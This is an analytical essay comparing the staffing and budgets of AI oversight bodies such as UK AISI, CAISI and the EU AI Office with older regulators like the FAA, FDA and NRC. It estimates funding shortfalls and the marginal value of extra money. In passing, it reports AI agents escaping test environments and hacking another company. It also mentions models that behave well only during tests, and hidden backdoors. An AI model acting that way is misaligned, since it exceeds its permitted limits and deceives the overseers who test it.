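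Developers may replace a model within months, in less time than the FDA takes to finish a standard drug review. *Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs, but proposes starting oversight early in development and estimating a model's capabilities at set points during training. This would probably take more expert staff per model than a single review of the finished product. If anything, rapid change is therefore a reason to set staffing ratios higher than those in older industries.

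The size of the older agencies also depended a lot on accidents and politics. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The collision was one of the accidents that led to much stricter aviation standards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Over the next two years the federal aviation agency's staff grew by half, from 17,110 to 25,805, according to FAA records. Busier skies and the arrival of jets explain some of that growth, but the danger of flying is very unlikely to have risen by 50%. In 1981 the staff fell by 23%, mainly because President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers.

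But an accident can also show that officials had underestimated a danger, and hiring more people afterwards then brings the agency closer to the size it should have been. Its current staffing therefore reflects learning as well as panic and political bargaining, and nobody can tell from the total how much each contributed. Studies of what extra staff achieve, such as those on bank supervision, are a better guide to how many people an AI oversight body needs.

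Analysts may also choose only industries that ended up heavily regulated. Suppose that of ten equally hazardous industries, four have ten inspectors per firm and six have one. The average is 4.6, but an analyst who looks only at the first four will get 10 and conclude that a typical industry is badly neglected. Even Stein and colleagues, who chose their cases systematically, studied only industries that already had audits. Choosing heavily regulated industries makes sense for showing how governments treat products they consider very dangerous, but it can't show that AI is one of those products.

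### AI as a normal technology, or as a catastrophic risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI needs exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. He writes of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

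The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against a licensing system for AI. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and the essay estimates that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. Blocking a release would therefore gain a few months at most, and governments would need ever stricter controls to gain more. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but it later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

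Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

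On this view, the loss of nearly 1,000 staff at CISA, the US cyber security agency, matters more than CAISI's small budget. CAISI would still be useful, because voluntary testing before release can give defenders time to prepare, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. Resilience also takes a lot of people. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so if one specialist could help 20 of them a year, hospitals alone would need 300 specialists, more than UK AISI's entire staff. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies.

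Their argument is weaker when the danger comes from the developer. They object that restricting releases punishes companies for what criminals do with their products. That objection doesn't apply to the AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies were running those agents themselves.

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe think that even the NRC and the FAA are too weak a standard for overseeing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that better governance and safety research are urgent because superintelligent AI could bring such great changes. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from each crash, which would be impossible after an AI accident that killed everyone.

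An AI regulator guarding against human extinction would need a much stricter limit than the NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor core, which is one in 10,000 a year. If a government accepted the same chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year, and the risk over a century would be about 1%. The regulator could still borrow the nuclear industry's principle that a company must prove its risk is below a set limit. More inspectors wouldn't help if nobody knew how to prove that. The government might then have to forbid the most dangerous systems, which could take fewer staff than approving them.

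### The older agencies when they were new

Comparing a three-year-old AI body with a century-old regulator may be unfair, since the older agencies also started small. The table compares them in their early years, with budgets in 2026 dollars. Prices are now about 19 times as high as in the late 1920s and about 34 times as high as in 1912.

| Body | Age | Staff | Inspectors or technical staff | Yearly budget |
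|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator, 1927 | Under 1 year | 234 | 15 inspectors | $10 million |
| US aviation regulator, 1929 | About 3 years | 1,337 | No figure | $83 million |
| US food and drug regulator, 1912 | 5 years after its law took effect | 146 (probably incomplete) | No figure (28 inspectors in 1907) | $33 million |
| UK AISI | 3 years | About 250 | Over 100 | $80 million |
| CAISSI | Almost 3 years | Perhaps 15 | No figure | $10 million |
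| EU AI Office | Over 2 years | Over 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | No figure |

Civil aviation regulation began in 1926 with the Air Commerce Act. Aviation businesses had pushed for federal safety standards, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* The new regulator, the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, hired 15 inspectors in its first year and hoped to have 50 in its second, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*. Fifty inspectors would have been 6% of its 821 staff in the second year. Many of the others probably built and maintained airways, routes marked with lights and radio beacons.

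The branch had approved nine aircraft designs by June 1927, 47 by June 1928 and 170 by June 1929, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*. If it reached 50 inspectors in the second year, it had 1.3 for each of the 38 designs approved that year. Each design got less attention than that ratio suggests, because inspectors also examined pilots and investigated accidents. By comparison, UK AISI has about five technical staff for each of the 20 frontier models assumed earlier.

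UK AISI's budget is therefore close to the aviation regulator's when it was the same age, while CAISSI's is close to what the regulator had in its first year. As a share of the national economy, the aviation regulator's 1929 budget was about twice UK AISI's and 130 times CAISSI's. But if inspection's share of that budget matched its 6% share of staff, it cost about $5 million in today's money, half of CAISSI's budget.

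The aviation regulator also grew quickly with its industry. Between 1927 and 1929 its staff rose almost sixfold and its budget eightfold, according to FAA figures. CAISSI's budget, by contrast, has barely changed.

Almost from the start, the aviation regulator had legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI still lack. Less than five months after its first head took office, its rules required licences for commercial pilots and for aircraft flying between states. It didn't enforce the rules until late March 1927, so that pilots had time to learn them, and according to the FAA, it paid little attention to enforcement at first.

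The early food and drug regulator was weaker. In the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, Congress gave the job of regulating food and drugs to the Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture. Opponents called the law "a Trojan horse with a bellyful of inspectors", according to the FDA historian Junod (2004). In 1907 the bureau selected its first 28 inspectors, who covered both food and medicines, from more than 2,000 applicants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*.

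The bureau's budget grew sixfold between 1906 and 1912, from $155,000 to $963,780, but its staff grew only from 110 to 146, according to *Harvey Washington Wiley, M.D.*, a biography of its head. The 1912 budget comes to $6,600 per employee, more than the first federal aviation inspector earned 14 years later, so the staff count probably leaves some people out, although the budget also paid for laboratories and equipment.

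In 1909 and 1910 the bureau's drug inspection laboratory examined more than 2,100 samples and recommended prosecution for 115, but few of those cases reached court. *How do Regulators Regulate?* (Law, 2006) argues that the bureau had limited power to deter companies from breaking the law. Safety review before sale began only in 1938, the year after a poisonous solvent in one drug killed more than 100 people. If AI regulators faced a similar 31-year wait, they would not have the power to review safety before sale until the 2050s.

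The early years of civilian nuclear power are not a good basis for comparing staff numbers. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing commercial reactors, but the AEC also made nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power, so its total staff is a poor guide to how many people worked on safety. It licensed only a handful of power reactors in the 1950s, and its rules had to cover a technology that few people had experience of running.

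According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to protect the public without slowing the industry's growth. In 1956 its safety advisers found too little evidence that an unusual reactor planned near Detroit would be safe, but the AEC allowed construction anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped. The AEC's conflicting duties gradually damaged its credibility, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation in 1975. The EU AI Office could face a similar conflict because it also has to encourage companies to adopt AI.

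### Rockets, pathogens and online platforms

Newer or smaller regulators may be a better comparison for particular features of AI. The figures below are rounded, and those for the pathogen programme are for the early 2020s.

| Regulator | Staff | What it oversees | Staff per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA commercial space office | About 150 (2024) | About 150 launches and re-entries a year | 1 |
| US programme for dangerous pathogens | No combined figure | About 230 organisations | – |
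| Ofcom's online safety teams | Over 400 (2025) | Over 100,000 online services | About 0.004 |

Like an AI regulator, the FAA's space office oversees a few fast-growing companies whose accidents could hurt bystanders. Its budget was about $42 million in 2024, or $280,000 per launch or re-entry. The office concentrates on danger to the public, and Congress has barred it from making most rules on passenger safety until 2028. An AI regulator could likewise check whether a model endangers outsiders and leave customers to judge whether it works well. But a copied model can be used anywhere for years, unlike a rocket, which flies briefly within a planned area.

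Pathogens are closer to AI in that they can be stolen and deliberately misused. Under the pathogen programme, American laboratories need permission to keep any of more than 60 dangerous organisms and toxins, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. Registrations last up to three years, so the 230 registered organisations need about 77 renewals a year. If each renewal took four inspectors two weeks, including travel and reports, the work would take about 13 full-time staff. Guarding the models of a few AI developers might take fewer.

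But inspections can miss dangers if the tests they rely on are faulty. In 2015 the US military discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade because its method of killing the bacteria and its checks afterwards had both failed. An AI tester could make a similar mistake by trusting an evaluation that missed a dangerous ability.

Britain's Ofcom is the best match for AI's wide range of uses. Its online safety work covers social networks, search engines and pornography sites, including many run from abroad. Ofcom has one employee for every 250 services, too few to inspect them all, so companies must assess their own risks, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. It began hiring before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and AI regulators could also hire before their laws pass. But online abuse happens every day,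 so Ofcom can learn from complaints where its rules are failing. A body trying to prevent a rare AI disaster gets few such warnings, so it needs more people to look for problems before anyone complains.

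## How large the shortfall is and whether it shows neglect

The histories of older regulators show how governments staffed them, but not how many people AI oversight needs. A few researchers and politicians have tried to estimate that directly. Nearly all their figures are at least twice what the American and EU bodies have now. Whether a gap that large shows neglect also depends on what more money would achieve, which none of the estimates measures.

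### Estimates based on other industries

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body that audits advanced AI directly would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They base this estimate mainly on the number of audit staff in older American regulatory regimes, scaled by revenue to a $25 billion AI industry.

| Regime | Audit staff | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
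|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings, radio devices, company accounts | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 |

The highest figure, in the nuclear row, is the least reliable. It comes from dividing a few dozen inspectors by about $0.36 billion, an estimate of what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity. Dividing the 36 inspectors listed in the paper's appendix by the nuclear industry's $35 billion of revenue would give only about 26 staff for AI.

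The aviation figure has a similar weakness. FAA documents didn't show how many people do each task, so the researchers assumed that staff were split equally among the listed tasks. Three-quarters of the 1,800 come from the service that oversees airlines, repair stations and pilots. Counting only the 450 or so in aircraft certification would cut the AI figure from about 720 to 180.

The researchers also asked 11 people how much work it takes to audit one model. Three worked at AI companies, three at regulators, three at non-profits and two at universities. Based on their answers, if the risks become high, each of four kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people a month: attacks on the model by weapons experts, tests of what it does as an agent, experiments with human users, and studies of its effects on society. Together, the tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Auditing 20 models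 a year would require roughly 70 to 670 full-time staff.

This range is too wide for planning a budget, and the answers date from early 2024, when AI agents could do much less. But it is based on the work itself rather than on revenue, which makes it better evidence than the table. It also fits the conclusion that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of staff, though its lower end is below 100.

### Estimates based on assigned tasks

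The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the American centre, CAISI, several jobs. The Institute for Progress sorted them into four groups and estimated the staff each would need. A full version of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, and a limited version, which would run basic tests and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million.

The think tank multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 a year per employee. The table's figures for the full version are calculated from the percentages the think tank gives.

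| Cost | Calculation ($ million) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI, and sharing findings | 3.5 + 24.6 + 13.7 + 10.2 | $52.0 million |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 others | 52.0 ÷ 10 to 52.0 ÷ 6 | $57–61 million |
| Other overheads, 10% | Total × 1.10 | $63–67 million |
| Contracts and grants (10%) and computing (8%) | Total × 1.18 | $74–79 million |

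These percentages account for all but $5 million to $10 million of the $84 million and imply a staff of about 165 to 185. The limited version would have about 57 people, almost four times the 15 or so that CAISSI may have now.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. The think tank allows only about $5 million a year for computing, which is what Anthropic spends on computing in a few hours. It also expects a set of tests to last many years without major changes, which seems optimistic when developers replace their models within months. Another assumption pushes the estimate up, because every administrator is budgeted at the rate for a top engineer.

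The bigger limitation is that the estimate is the cost of the tasks in the Action Plan. If the plan had included twice as much work, the estimated need would have roughly doubled, even if AI were no more dangerous.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, has suggested a similar sum with less explanation. He thinks the centre will need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill provides $20 million. Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

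### Estimates for the EU

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wanted the AI Office's compliance and safety units to have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) pointed out that the Commission had promised 200 people to enforce its law on online platforms, and that the British institute already had over 150 when only about 30 EU staff were implementing the AI Act. He didn't estimate how many staff each task would need.

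The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this number but not the calculation behind it, so it deserves less weight than the Institute for Progress's figure.

### The range of the shortfall

The table compares these estimates with current resources. It includes the Federation of American Scientists' range for an expanded American centre.

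| Estimate | Need | Now | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, limited version (Institute for Progress) | $26 million | $10 million | $16 million |
| CAISSI, full version (Institute for Progress) | $84 million | $10 million | $74 million |
| CAISSI (Obernolte) | About $100 million | $10 million | About $90 million |
| CAISSI (Federation of American Scientists) | $67–155 million | $10 million | $57–145 million |
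| EU supervision of general-purpose models (Pour Demain) | 160 staff by 2030 | 71 staff | 89 staff |
| EU compliance and safety units (Voss) | 200 staff | 71 staff | 129 staff |

The American shortfall is therefore between $16 million and $145 million a year, and the EU's is about 90 to 130 people. CAISSI would have to grow to between 2.6 and 15.5 times its current size, and the EU units to between 2.3 and 2.8 times theirs. The administration's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for the limited version of CAISSI but fall $57 million short of the full one.

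The EU gap should shrink sooner. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people, probably for the same 40 or so posts that Politis mentions. If the office fills them all, the gap will fall to roughly 50 to 90 people.

None of these works estimates what Britain needs. UK AISI has about 250 staff and $80 million a year, so it already matches the full version of CAISSI. But the Institute for Progress checked its staffing against UK AISI, and Voss used UK AISI as an example, so their agreement that other governments need a body of about that size is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Britain also chose that size without showing that it was enough.

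### What another $10 million would achieve

A problem can be short of money without being the best place to spend more. People who compare causes often assume that returns fall as spending grows, because an organisation does its most useful work first. A common version of this assumption uses a logarithm:

V = k × ln(B)

V is the value of the organisation's work, B is its yearly budget in millions of dollars, and k is how much V rises each time B grows by a given proportion. An extra $10 million raises V by k × ln((B + 10) ÷ B).

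- At CAISSI, ln(20 ÷ 10) = 0.693.
- At the NRC, ln(981.5 ÷ 971.5) = 0.0102.

If k is the same for both, the money does about 68 times as much good at CAISSI, because it doubles CAISSI's budget and adds only 1% to the other. The advantage shrinks as CAISSI's budget grows.

| CAISSI's budget | Gain (multiples of k) | Average gain per extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $20 million | 0.69 | 0.69 |
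| $20 million to $26 million | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| $26 million to $84 million | 1.17 | 0.20 |

The first $10 million would provide roughly a third of the benefit of the whole $74 million. If the formula is right, getting CAISSI a modest increase soon therefore matters more than whether it eventually needs $84 million or $155 million.

But the formula takes a lot for granted:

1. **Equal value.** It uses the same k for both agencies, although the NRC can shut a reactor and CAISSI can't stop a release. If CAISSI does a tenth as much good per doubling, its advantage falls from 68 times to about seven.
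2. **No minimum size.** If a testing centre needs $26 million to do anything useful, an extra $10 million achieves almost nothing and an extra $16 million achieves a lot.
3. **The right budget.** Adding the rest of NIST's AI work to CAISSI's budget gives $56 million and cuts the advantage to 16 times. If everyone who does similar testing spends $500 million between them, an invented figure, the advantage is less than two to one. A fair comparison would then also have to add the nuclear companies' own spending on safety.
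4. **Prompt and sensible spending.** It assumes both agencies can hire good people with the money as soon as they get it.
5. **No cuts elsewhere.** The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST could move money to CAISSI from its other programmes, which would then do less.

The formula also fails at a budget of zero, where it gives the first dollar infinite value. The ratio of 68 is best read as the advantage CAISSI gets from being small, before considering any evidence about how well it would use the money.

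The result also doesn't mean that Congress should take $10 million from the NRC, because companies' fees pay for most of the NRC's budget and cutting it would mainly lower their bills.

### Whether money can buy the experts

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts who test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST left about a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted, which supports his claim.

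Government bodies also compete with each other for specialists. Poland decided to create one AI regulator partly because it feared that many agencies would bid for the same few people, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. If CAISSI hired 150 technical staff, some would probably come from UK AISI or from non-profits such as METR, so the world would gain fewer than 150 testers.

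These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but UK AISI has shown that a government body can recruit such people without matching the companies' pay. Kratsios himself wants specialists to come for limited "tours of duty", so they would give up a high salary for only a few years. NIST can also pay senior researchers more than the ordinary federal maximum. Paying each of 150 people an extra $200,000 a year would add $30 million to the $84 million before overheads. A shortage of experts therefore makes the gap more expensive to close, but the gap could still be harmful.

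### Whether staff can achieve much without powers

More staff may achieve little at a body that can't make companies act. More money also wouldn't give CAISSI a permanent leader or end the halt on publication, so another $10 million might only produce more unpublished reports.

But much of the centre's assigned work needs no power over companies. Part of the $52 million for its main tasks pays for advising officials, writing standards and sharing findings. The centre can also test open models without asking their developers, since anyone can download them. This work would be useful even if only the White House read the results, but more useful if the centre could publish them.

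The objection hardly applies to the EU AI Office. A new tester in Brussels may therefore do more good than one in Washington, even though the EU units already have several times as many staff.

### Whether others already do the work

New York launched the first state-run programme for testing AI models in November, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. Even if each gave only one day a week, they would do the work of 16 full-time staff, about as many as CAISSI may have. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't replace testing before release.

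AI companies test their own models too, and they have far more people and computers than any government. The Institute for Progress allowed for this. It budgeted few CAISSI staff for measuring models' general abilities because companies already do that well, and it expects other departments to help with tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its $84 million therefore covers only the remaining work. Experience in the older industries doesn't support leaving that work to companies, since Boeing had far more engineers than the FAA and still failed to tell it about the stronger MCAS.

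### Whether governments will respond in time

Britain reacted quickly to the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked another company, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British government announced the extra £120 million for UK AISI within about two days of the shutdowns.

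Officials must have prepared the package before the PHP shutdowns, so the government was slower than the timing suggests. Still, it promised the money about three months after the first disclosure, which is quick for a public budget. This suggests that a shortfall today may partly close without anyone campaigning about neglect.

Other governments saw the same incidents, but in the United States CAISI still had $10 million a year in November. The difference suggests that a government responds faster if it already has a respected institute to fund. Britain could expand UK AISI, whereas Congress would be expanding a much weaker centre.

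Waiting also works only if the first incident is survivable, as the hacks of 2026 were. Even then, new staff would need months to arrive and learn the work.

Extra money is more useful early if a later response is expected. Suppose CAISSI's budget will rise to $100 million in two years whatever anyone does. An extra $10 million would then be worth 0.69 × k in each of the next two years under the logarithmic formula, but only 0.10 × k a year after that. Early money would be about seven times as valuable, provided CAISSI could spend it in time.

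### Governance work or technical safety research

The comparison with older agencies shows donors that a sum that would barely affect the NRC could double the budget of the main American AI testing body. It does not show what the same sum would achieve in technical safety research, which develops ways to make AI systems behave as intended, because nuclear staff ratios do not measure how much researchers already spend or how close they are to a solution.

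Under the logarithmic formula, the next dollar in each field is worth k ÷ B. In an invented example, governance work receives $100 million and technical research $400 million. Governance is four times as neglected, but a donor should still prefer technical research if its k is more than four times as large. The comparison is hard because informed people disagree far more about k than about budgets.

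The two fields also overlap. UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 research projects, an average of £450,000 each. Its backers include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The Institute for Progress includes research on hidden backdoors in its costs for CAISSI. It calls the backdoor research an open problem and thinks many more staff could work on it before returns fell much.

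Each field also makes the other more useful. Hiring more testers achieves little if nobody knows how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests, and only technical research can solve that problem. A new safety method is of limited use if no outsider can check that the developer applied it properly. A donor who thinks current tests are badly unreliable has good reason to favour research, but more testers are the better choice if the tests are decent and governments run too few of them.

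Hiring can also reduce safety research, since many people who could test models for a government could do that research instead. When a government recruits a researcher from a non-profit, its budget includes the salary but not the discoveries that person would have made there.

Private donors also can't simply give CAISSI $10 million. The EPIC Act would create a foundation through which they could support fellowships and other projects at NIST, but Congress hasn't passed it. For now, donors mostly pay for think tanks, training and campaigns. To break even on average, a $1 million campaign would have to raise the chance of Congress adding $74 million for one year by about 1.4 percentage points. That seems possible, but OpenAI and more than twenty organisations have already asked for more money for the centre or its parent agency. The campaign for a larger CAISSI may therefore be much less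 neglected than CAISSI itself.
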